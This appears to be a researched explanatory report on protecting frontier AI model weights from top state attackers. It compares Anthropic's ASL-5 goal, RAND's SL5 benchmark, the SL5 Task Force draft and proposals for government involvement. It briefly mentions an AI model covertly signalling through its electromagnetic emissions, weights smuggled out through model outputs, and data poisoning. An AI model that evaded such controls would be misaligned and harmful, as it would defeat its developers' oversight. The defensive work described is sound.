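# Meeting the ASL-5 security standard: protecting frontier AI model weights from the most capable states

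## What the ASL-5 goal asks for, and how RAND defines the highest security level

The ASL-5 standard for weights security is a proposed level of protection strong enough to stop even the best-resourced governments from stealing the most advanced AI models. Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at the AI developer Anthropic, set it as a goal in *The Checklist* (2024), an essay on what a company like Anthropic must do for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a scale of precautions that Anthropic introduced in 2023. Anthropic never spelled out the fifth level. The main source of detail on what it would take to stop the best-resourced governments is RAND, a US non-profit research organisation with its own five-step scale.

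### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they contain most of what a developer gets for the money it spends on training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wants to reproduce such weights needs the same computing power, plus the training data and the algorithmic know-how. A thief needs only the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, and enough computing power to run the finished model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than $0.005 for roughly 750 words.

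Theft also undoes the developer's safety work. Many of a commercial model's safeguards, such as classifiers that screen questions and answers, monitoring, and the power to close an account, run on the developer's servers and don't protect a stolen copy. The copy keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but whoever holds the weights can remove them with further training. The developer also can't recall a copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

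RAND also had a practical reason to focus on weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice and block, and most people who work with a model need its answers, not the file. Architectures and many algorithmic secrets are small enough for an engineer to memorize. These secrets are unpublished research findings that would help a rival build a comparable model without stealing the weights. Bowman lists them separately and calls them potentially much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives them their own set of security levels because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people. A developer could fully meet the ASL-5 goal for weights and still lose its secrets through a departing employee.

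### Bowman's two security items

Bowman sorts his goals into three chapters by how capable the developer's best models are. Chapter 1 covers preparation. Chapter 2 begins when the best models start to qualify as transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that could replace a human in any remote job, including AI research. Chapter 3 covers broadly superhuman models and has no goals, because he hopes the work will be finished by then.

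"Meeting the ASL-5 Standard for Weights Security" opens Chapter 2. Bowman writes that by this stage, AI systems are visibly close to starting an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. He says developers should be ready for TAI-level weights to become "one of the most sought-after and geopolitically important resources in history". A developer must therefore withstand top-priority attacks by the most advanced state or state-supported attackers. He expects this to take unprecedented measures, probably including air gaps, which leave a protected system with no network connection to the outside world. He accepts that such measures would dramatically restrict most human researchers' ability to do their work.

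The position of the item on the list is easy to misread. In Chapter 2 Anthropic's scale would put the models themselves at ASL-4; models that warrant ASL-5 precautions arrive in Chapter 3. Bowman thus wants the fifth level of weight security a full stage before the models that give the level its name. He warns that Chapter 2 could end abruptly if AI-assisted research took off, which would leave no time to build anything. (Some critics think even his date too late.)

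His Chapter 1 item on the ASL-3 and ASL-4 standards describes much milder requirements. In his view, ASL-3 is not a huge departure from familiar industry practice. ASL-4, which he thinks early TAI will probably require, means defending against all but the most sophisticated attacks by nation-states. He calls it a rough upper limit on what Anthropic could do "without heavily interfering with our research and deployment efforts". ASL-5 means defending against those most sophisticated attacks too, and the company can't meet it while working as it does now.

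Bowman wrote the essay in a personal capacity, with Anthropic's permission and drawing on many internal discussions. He states that nothing in it is a firm commitment on the company's behalf and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. The ASL-5 item is one paragraph that identifies an attacker and one likely measure but does not specify the rest of the standard.

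### A standard that Anthropic never wrote

Anthropic created the ASL scale in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework. Early versions relied on if-then commitments, under which Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards if a model passed a given capability threshold. The company worked out the lower levels and postponed the others. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025 and was the last version built on the scale, has sections for an ASL-3 deployment standard and an ASL-3 security standard, but none for ASL-4 or ASL-5 standards.

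In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined", hoping to fill in the detail once it knew more about the models. By 2026 it doubted that one company could meet the higher levels alone, and it quoted as an example RAND's judgement that the top security level was "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

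The 2026 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* retired the ASL terms only in part, contrary to some reports. In an appendix to version 3.4 (2026), effective 8 July, the company keeps the levels as names for protections that it already maintains. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly still sorts existing models into those under ASL-2 and those under ASL-3 protection. The company drops the levels for future capabilities, where it has found lists of specific controls "overly rigid", so an ASL-5 standard is no longer in prospect.

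Three things replaced the higher levels: a table that sets out Anthropic's own plans and separate industry-wide recommendations for each capability threshold, a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public but non-binding goals, and Risk Reports published every three to six months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when it lacked the required safeguards, but did not lower any safeguards already in place.

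The threshold closest to Bowman's TAI is for automated research and development. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI-driven research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. At that point, Anthropic plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched these projects. It recommends that every developer in the industry make a strong argument that weight theft will not significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, including teams backed by top-tier states. Anthropic writes that this would likely mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but it does not commit to following the recommendation unilaterally.

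That recommendation fits poorly with RAND's definitions, because SL4 stops most standard operations by leading states and SL5 is meant for their top-priority operations. Anthropic would set the requirement by the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, which leaves it some room to adjust. But the level it names, SL4, is one below SL5, the level that matches Bowman's attacker.

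### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them government security specialists, senior staff of frontier AI companies and specialists in insider threats. Their framework begins with the attacker. They sort operations into five classes of operational capacity (OC), each of which includes the abilities of the classes below it. OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and OC2 a capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. The definitions of the upper three, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full, are these:

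| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker already has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, with varied expertise | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
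| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built over decades |

OC3 also includes insiders, who have far less money and skill than a crime syndicate but start with access to sensitive systems. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. The top nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they prioritise most. The billion-dollar OC5 budget understates an attacker's resources because it covers a single operation. RAND points out that states build tools once and reuse them, so the next attack costs much less than the capability behind it.

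The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access to systems
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion

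The experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. They judged eight of the 38 vectors infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them. The categories are also independent, so even excellent software security does not protect against a bribed employee.

Each of the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) is the security a system needs against the attacker class with the same number. RAND gave each level a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimates to be the minimum. The researchers first placed each measure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the attack vector it guards against, then adjusted the lists in repeated consultation with the experts. They present the benchmarks as a guide for security teams and say they did not intend to write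 a complete standard.

### The SL5 benchmark and the word "plausibly"

SL5 includes everything in the four levels below it and adds extreme isolation. Except in production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, under rules that would prevent even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Everyone who enters is supervised, devices are routinely inspected, and technicians disable most means of communication in the hardware itself. The developer must also counter side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces of a computer's activity. Key hardware components need formal verification, a mathematical proof that they behave as specified.

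SL5 also requires the developer to write its own software and build its own hardware, or obtain them from an extremely reliable source. The developer must search for vulnerabilities before attackers find them, give personal protection to executives and to staff who handle sensitive material, and match the protection that the US government requires for its most closely held secrets. SL5 calls for eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. Security takes priority over restoring a failed production system, so engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix it.

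These measures are concrete examples of the restrictions on researchers that Bowman mentioned. RAND's experts disagreed about such restrictions. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them is cut drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

Production use is the hardest part because a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet. RAND believed in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It called for new hardware that would let software use the weights without exposing them. RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would likely take help from the national security community. Since then, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*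 has presented a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, and a separate group, the SL5 Task Force, has produced a standard.

RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, or most of that attacker's operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable institutions. The experts disagreed too much to support a firmer claim. Some thought that the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever present a significant hurdle to OC5.

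Most of the evidence that might settle the matter is secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates based on detected operations will therefore be too low, and RAND assumes that states have methods outside experts have yet to discover. If a developer has never noticed a theft, that is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. It warns that companies will have a significantly harder time if their own country's intelligence services operate against targets at home.

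SL5 is the best available reading of Bowman's goal, because his "top-priority attacks by the most advanced state or state-supported attackers" is essentially OC5. But ASL-5 and SL5 belong to different schemes. ASLs were meant to indicate when Anthropic needs stronger precautions for a model, both in deploying it and in guarding its weights. RAND's levels cover only theft. They indicate how much security is needed against a given attacker, but not whether a particular model needs that much.

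An ASL standard and a RAND security level with the same number are not necessarily equally strong either. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced the first use of ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. That same month, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders whom a state has compromised, from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It reasoned that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risks in question. RAND's SL3 is designed in large part to stop insiders. RAND's example is a senior member of the research team, whom ASL-3 security may well not be required to stop.

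## The case that a private lab can reach the standard if it prepares early

The SL5 Task Force agrees with RAND that current practice falls well short of SL5, but argues that a lab could reach it within a few years if it starts the slow work now. The task force is a non-profit, cross-industry group that began work in March 2025 at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. It wants frontier labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Until then, a lab would prepare its buildings, hardware and staff, but could otherwise work much as it does today.

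Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) released version 0.1 of the group's draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March and posted it as a preprint in May. Around 100 people worked on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre providers. Those thanked include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though the acknowledgements don't imply that they endorse everything in the draft. The web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026), updated in June, is still version 0.1 and contains 43 controls.

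The task force argues that a lab can do most of the work by private means, though not all of it, and that a lab that waits until the need is urgent will be too late. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that SL5, unlike the levels below it, will require industry and government to work together. The draft likewise marks places where government help may be necessary.

### Why buildings, chips and staff come first

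Version 0.1 covers only measures with long lead times. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large US government catalogue of security controls, that lists what to add or change for SL5. The task force has left most of the controls in existing high-security baselines to later versions. A lab would need those too, so meeting every requirement in the draft would not be enough to reach SL5.

Chips are the clearest example of why a lab must prepare early. Manufacturers must design security features into a chip before production, and those features take years to develop. A lab that waits until the chip goes on sale to raise its requirements can't influence the design. Shielding should be included in a building's construction plans. Staff vetting requires investigators, legal advice and a monitoring programme, and it must cover people who may already hold critical jobs.

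RAND's separate work on algorithmic secrets supports this order. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that might need high security within several years to start early on facilities, personnel screening and supply chain checks, and warn that building and accrediting isolated facilities can take years. For the highest levels of security, though, they also recommend exploring partnerships with the national security community early.

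The six-month target has less support. The draft contains no budget or schedule for the switch, so a reader can't check whether six months would be enough even for a well-prepared lab. The SL5 Task Force also predicts, on its project web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that if labs carry on as they are, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research.

Thiergart argued in 2025 that AI labs can't simply copy what governments do, because labs work under different constraints. Many of their technical staff aren't US citizens, and some can't be replaced. US security clearances take too long. Strict division of information between teams would reduce productivity too much, and few leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The task force therefore tried to reuse government methods where they fit and replace them where they didn't.

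### An isolated network with a smaller zone inside it

Researchers develop, train and internally use the protected models on the air-gapped SL5 network. The network can still include several sites, such as a data centre in one state and an office in San Francisco, so engineers don't have to work at the data centre. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data.

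Weight Enclaves sit inside this network. Only systems that need direct access to the weights belong there, namely those that train the model, run it, fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) or examine its internal workings. An enclave blocks all software by default, and engineers must test each program and sign it cryptographically before it can run there. Everything else stays in the wider network under looser rules, including experiments that AI models write and run. Those experiments run in confined environments with few privileges, so an AI can run untested code without direct access to weights.

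Each enclave occupies a single physical facility, and no network cable may directly connect two enclaves. Each enclave has a controlled connection to the wider SL5 network because researchers need the model's answers. An attacker who took over the machines inside could try to send the weights out through that connection.

### The bandwidth limit as a worked example

Thiergart and colleagues would put a hardware cap on how much data can leave an enclave per second. They intend the cap to hold even if an attacker defeats the other defences undetected. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever the method.

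Suppose that a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the shortest time in which they could leave. The speeds and the model size here are illustrative and don't come from the standard:

| Outbound limit | Most data that can leave in a day | Time for 2 terabytes to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 10.8 gigabytes | about 185 days |
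| 100 megabits per second | 1.08 terabytes | about 44 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 10.8 terabytes | about 4.4 hours |

The calculation assumes that the thief can use the whole connection around the clock and can't compress the weights. The requirement, in section 3.9 of the standard, sets no figure. Each organisation must choose a limit to suit its model's size and the attackers it expects, so that theft becomes infeasible "within acceptable time scales". An appendix lists the specific thresholds as an open question.

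A 185-day delay is useful, but it isn't a complete defence against an attacker who plans years ahead. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a leak lasting days or weeks gives a response team time to intervene, while one lasting months or years may leave the thief with an outdated model. The cap therefore works best alongside monitoring, and for models the lab replaces often.

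An upload limit also depends on the weights being much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls where it fails. Halving the size of the model halves the time needed to steal it, and better compression of the weights would have the same effect. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt helped popularise upload limits in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He estimated a 25% chance, roughly, that such a limit could fairly cheaply force thieves to break into the building. In a later comment he found the approach somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to favour smaller models.

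Private companies can already build some kinds of bandwidth limits. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit outgoing data, among protections aimed mainly at non-state attackers. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a 2026 hardware prototype that limits bandwidth for each tray of chips. A group called Amodo built it to help verify agreements about AI. Neither example shows that a limit would hold against a top-priority state operation.

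The cap does almost nothing to protect short secrets. A 10-kilobyte text file, several pages long, would cross a 1-megabit connection in under a tenth of a second. If the lab made the cap a thousand times stricter, the file would still be out in 80 seconds, and researchers could hardly use the model. An important algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart noted. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring a model's answers for hidden data, which may slow bulk theft of weights enough but doesn't prevent the loss of small secrets. People can also pass on such secrets in conversation, without using the network. The draft requires a lab to protect its research and software too, but for these the lab has to rely mostly on the security of its rooms and staff.

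### Shielded rooms

Once stealing the weights over the network is slow enough, a thief has more reason to carry them out physically or to pick up signals from the equipment. To counter this, the draft proposes putting every machine and workstation on the SL5 network inside a "Red Zone", a room built to the applicable parts of Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, the US rules for facilities that handle highly sensitive intelligence.

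Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. The rooms are soundproofed and have no windows except where safety codes require them. Shielding blocks radio signals, and separate power equipment prevents anyone from inferring the computers' activity from the electricity supply. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. They enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admit only authorised people and stop anyone from following them in. Inside an enclave, the racks that process protected models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. This is partly because an advanced AI model might use its own electromagnetic emissions to communicate covertly.

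Specialists disagree about how much of this is worth paying for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts about protecting algorithmic secrets, and some with a traditional cybersecurity background doubted that shielded rooms were necessary or cost-effective. Those from the intelligence world mostly thought the rooms essential against states, and they may have better reasons than they can publish.

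### Chips that don't trust their own computer

A host computer normally controls the AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of a model's calculations. Attackers who take over the host may be able to read an accelerator's memory. The draft therefore requires the accelerator to protect its data from the host. The chip receives encrypted data and decrypts it only internally, after blocking the host's access to the relevant memory. It encrypts the results before restoring that access. It also encrypts its traffic with other accelerators and rejects unsigned code. Its encryption keys stay in hardware that the host can't read.

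Current commercial chips don't do all of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the draft's main example, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area of the host's main processor, but SL5 would need the accelerator itself to control them. Commercial security designs also don't cover physical attacks, while the SL5 chip must resist an attacker who has it on a workbench. And existing products can't stop an attacker from combining individually harmless, authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data.

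Thiergart and colleagues see two promising ways to close that last gap. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the need for users to trust the host's processor and checks that tasks run in an approved order. Alternatively, a lab could restrict its chips to running larger blocks of code that it has verified can't leak data, alone or in combination. A lab could do this without a chipmaker's cooperation, though its software would be more complicated. The other hardware features depend on the vendors. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, so chips may be the weakest part of the argument that a lab can prepare on its own.

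### Five tiers of vetting, and never one person alone

Every job at the lab gets one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and the lab checks their answers against sources that a private company may lawfully consult. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and their references. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From SenL-3 up, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From SenL-4 up, they must also give notice of travel, and at SenL-5 they accept further restrictions that continue after they leave.

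Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. The lab also decides which sensitive operations on weights and their encryption keys need approval from two people, one of them a SenL-5 custodian. It can enforce this technically, for example by splitting a key between the two. A single bribed or blackmailed employee then can't complete a theft by these routes, though two people acting together still could.

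The vetting scheme follows a pattern that recurs in the draft. Where a government would use something that a company can't freely obtain, the authors offer the nearest private equivalent and admit that it may be weaker:

| Government resource | Private substitute | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances | Five sensitivity levels with private background checks | Whether private vetting can be good enough |
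| Official accreditation of secure rooms | Certification by the lab's own security chief or site manager | Whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance |
| Encryption devices certified by the NSA for classified use | Two independently made devices validated to a lower standard | Whether that standard is sufficient |
| The Trusted Foundry programme for secure chip supply | Lists of qualified suppliers, inspection and testing for counterfeits | How to secure parts that would benefit from the programme |

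### What SL5 would cost research and products

Researchers would notice the ban on interactive coding first. Inside a Weight Enclave, they can't write code, run it against the model and adjust it after seeing the result. They must write the program elsewhere and have it tested and signed before running it. The ban also affects safety research, because studying a model's internal workings requires direct access to its weights. Teams can still try ideas on lower-risk models in the wider network, but this helps only to the extent that those models resemble the protected one.

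Training across several sites may become impossible. The machines in a training run constantly exchange updates to the weights, and under the draft any transfer above an enclave's bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted physical media. The draft's one suggestion, labeled speculative, is a form of distributed training in which each site works separately and couriers carry the updates between sites once a day. A lab that has spread its computing power over several regions would have to concentrate it or train very differently.

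The design's largest commercial drawback is that it can't serve customers, because no part of the SL5 network is accessible to the public. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab close to fully automating AI research, when they expect a frontier model to be worth more for internal research than for sales. If they are wrong, a lab at SL5 couldn't sell its best product, though it could still sell models it hasn't designated for SL5 protection. In 2025 Thiergart listed it as an open question whether a lab could keep running models at SL5 at all. The later draft allows this for internal use.

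Limited bandwidth would make it hard to add customers back. Data centres that serve models often handle hundreds of gigabytes of traffic a day, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, while a 1-megabit connection can send out less than 11. Compression could narrow the gap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues shrank AI-written text to about a tenth of its size without losing anything, and to 3% or 4% by having a model rewrite its answers more briefly. If a service sent out 200 gigabytes of text a day, lossless compression would reduce that to about 20 gigabytes, still nearly twice what the connection can carry. The rewritten version would fit, but customers would get a different answer.

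They also tested a more extreme arrangement, in which a weak model outside the protected zone drafts an answer, asks ten yes-or-no questions of a strong model inside it, and then revises the draft. On problems the weak model had failed and the strong one had solved, the revised answers were right 23% to 72% of the time on five easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on three harder ones. But when the weak model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most of the eight benchmarks and better on two, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the extra reasoning. The method is still far from letting customers use a model they can't access directly.

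### Three questions the authors leave open

Thiergart and colleagues single out three uncertainties that could change the architecture or the policy. Starting early helps with these to very different degrees.

**Staff vetting.** They don't know whether a private company can vet people well enough for SL5, or whether it needs the government's help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They describe their scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance programme, but call private vetting "inherently limited". They also haven't settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, or how much of the monitoring they want is legal in states such as California and Illinois. Just Security's *Vetting foreign AI talent* notes that firms with export-controlled technology have for decades used formal plans to manage foreign employees'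 access, and suggests that AI labs adapt them. Starting early gives a lab time to build all this, but doesn't give its investigators access to government records.

A model needs outside data, and an attacker can plant material in it that corrupts the model or manipulates it later. The draft requires all external data to stay in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people must review at least a sample of what the screening holds back. The draft acknowledges that even the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It requires labs to invest in better detection, but warns that the necessary breakthroughs may not come. A lab can therefore build the staging area early, but it can't be sure of having adequate detection.

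**Long-distance links.** Nobody on the project could establish whether a lab can secure a connection between distant sites against the most capable states, even with several validated encryption devices in series. If it can't, large transfers would have to use physical media, which would severely constrain training across sites or rule it out. The project calls for security analysis of the links and, if large transfers do require physical media, for new ways to train under that restriction. Early planning could help a great deal, because a lab that puts enough computing power for its largest training run in one facility would not need long-distance links for training.

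## The case that it takes a partnership with government

Supporters of a partnership with government argue that a lab on its own will spend too little on security, and that money can't buy some of the defences it needs. They disagree about how large the state's role should be. Some want the state to set rules for private labs and share intelligence with them. Others want it to own the most secure data centres, or to direct the whole effort to build advanced AI.

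### Why a lab would spend too little

Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that a company suffers only a fraction of the harm that a compromised AI system could cause. The essay, written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants a backdoor in a system for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to pay for better protection.

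Suppose, using invented numbers, that SL5 would cost a lab $5 billion and cut the chance of a successful theft by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that a theft would cost the lab $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. The lab's expected saving is then $2 billion, so SL5 is a bad investment for the lab's shareholders. The expected saving for society as a whole is $20 billion, four times the cost of SL5.

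Competition makes this worse, because a lab that invests heavily in security loses ground to rivals that don't. The investment takes money, and SL5's restrictions on researchers would also slow the lab's work. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn in the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that a lab may hold back on security if it thinks its peers are doing the same. A rule that applied to every US lab would remove the disadvantage against US rivals, but not against labs in China.

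Mitch and colleagues also give the opposing case, that labs already want to protect their intellectual property and reputation, they have money and technical expertise, and several have published security frameworks. But those frameworks aren't legally binding, and they differ on when and how a lab must tighten security. Nevo noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

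Still, a subsidy or a law could correct poor incentives while labs kept control of their own security. The argument for a closer partnership depends on what a lab that wants strong security could not get by itself.

### What only a state can supply

Even the SL5 Task Force admits that private vetting of personnel may not be enough. Nevo wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US infrastructure, to develop screening for AI staff with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. This may require exceptions to employment law, and Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Nevo also wants key employees to get security clearances faster, so that officials can share classified information with them.

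Intelligence agencies can also watch foreign hackers across many targets, while a lab mostly sees attacks on itself. Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, reported a September warning from the NSA, the FBI and CISA about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Distillation doesn't copy weights, but the warning is an example of what agencies can tell labs. Attackers can read a public warning too, so agencies have reason to save their most sensitive evidence for people with clearances.

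Nevo argues that commercial testers can't reproduce the most advanced state techniques, and proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA test strategically important AI systems every quarter. The agencies would exploit undisclosed software flaws, break into facilities, deceive staff, and check whether the defences hold against someone with an insider's credentials. The government has also kept some of its anti-tamper technology to itself, and Nevo wants it to release or license more.

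Labs would also need to share information with government. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of a significant breach at OpenAI in 2023. The company didn't notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, without links to a foreign government. An intelligence agency might have been better able to check that.

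### Nevo's sprint

Nevo proposes that the US government spend two to three years developing the tools for SL5. The aim, as in the SL5 Task Force's plan, is to have the option of SL5. The White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the work, which falls into five areas. In the table, CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, and DARPA is the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

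| Area | Main tasks | Agencies with leading roles |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the code that labs depend on, replace insecure parts, extend formal verification | NSA, CISA and DARPA |
| Hardware | Transfer anti-tamper technology, develop chips that resist physical attack, map and secure supply chains | National Science Foundation, DARPA and Commerce |
| Personnel | Screen staff, control access to weights, protect employees from threats | CISA, with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency and CAISI |
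| Facilities | Study, test and build SL5 data centres | Departments of Defense and Energy, with CAISI for the initial study |
| Shared operations | Run the quarterly attack exercises, collect and share intelligence on threats | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA and other intelligence agencies |

The facilities are the most ambitious part. Officials would first study whether they could convert existing sites, then fund small pilot centres that could run finished models but not train large new ones. A pilot centre could also store a model's weights in an emergency, if a lab discovered after training that they needed far better protection.

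Full-scale construction would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. Nevo gives no total for the other four areas and no completion date for the buildings. The government would own the sites and run them through public-private partnerships, much as the Department of Energy runs its national laboratories. Only vetted people needed to operate a site could enter it.

Nevo doesn't settle who would hold the weights, which leaves a large gap in the plan. Agencies might apply the new protections after receiving a model from a company, or companies might use them directly, whether by choice or because the law required it. If a company's most valuable model were kept in a government building, the company and the government would need to agree in advance who could run it, change it or refuse access.

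### Rules and support for private labs

Mitch and colleagues looked for ways to raise security while developers kept their models. They studied US security regimes for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards, and interviewed 17 experts. In those industries, the bodies that created the regimes believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The report describes four approaches for AI:

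- **Mandatory standards.** Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Department of Commerce. It could inspect developers of high-risk models, order penetration tests, impose penalties and suspend operations.
- **Authorisation for federal use.** Developers would have to meet security standards before federal agencies could use their models. A company could avoid the rules by giving up that business.
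- **Industry certification.** A consortium would set standards, use outside auditors and remove its certificate from members that failed.
- **Voluntary collaboration.** Labs would regulate themselves, while government helped with standards, intelligence, penetration testing and staff vetting.

The researchers don recommend one approach, because they think the choice should depend on how dangerous policymakers believe AI could become. But if the goal is SL5, their comparison favors mandatory standards, the only approach they rate "high" for security and the only one they credit with defending against nation-state threats. Mandatory standards also place the heaviest burden on industry. The voluntary approach, which comes closest to what labs could accept without new law, gets their lowest security rating.

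IAPS, drawing on 21 experts, recommends more specific public support. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write a data centre security standard in phases, starting with current best practice and later adding protection against sophisticated state attackers. Governments could use the standard in their purchasing and export rules. DARPA would appoint one programme manager for AI hardware security and another for physical supply chains. Companies would report security incidents, and the US would shift critical components away from Chinese suppliers.

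The IAPS proposal is cheaper and quicker to begin than Nevo's building programme, but it depends on private operators to turn standards and research into secure facilities. Like the SL5 Task Force, Grunewald and Brass Gershovich want operators to include security features from the start.

### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that no private company could protect superintelligence from a determined Chinese intelligence effort. He predicted that the US would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He suggested this could be a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with its defence contractors, and didn't insist on formal nationalisation. The core researchers would move to a secure site and work under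 government security rules.

Nevo proposes that the government build a vault and help defend it, while Aschenbrenner proposes that the government in effect control the research project inside. Security is only one of Aschenbrenner's reasons, since he also expects superintelligence to determine military power. Someone could therefore accept his view of the threat and still prefer a narrower solution.

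| Proposal | Who would own the facility | Who would hold the weights | Who would control access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo | Government | Not settled | The public-private operator, which would admit only vetted people |
| Mitch and colleagues | Private companies | The developer | The developer, under government rules in the strictest version |
| IAPS | Private companies | The developer | The developer and data centre operator, following a new standard |
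| Aschenbrenner | Possibly a joint venture | The national project | Government, in effect |

### What the US government had done by late 2026

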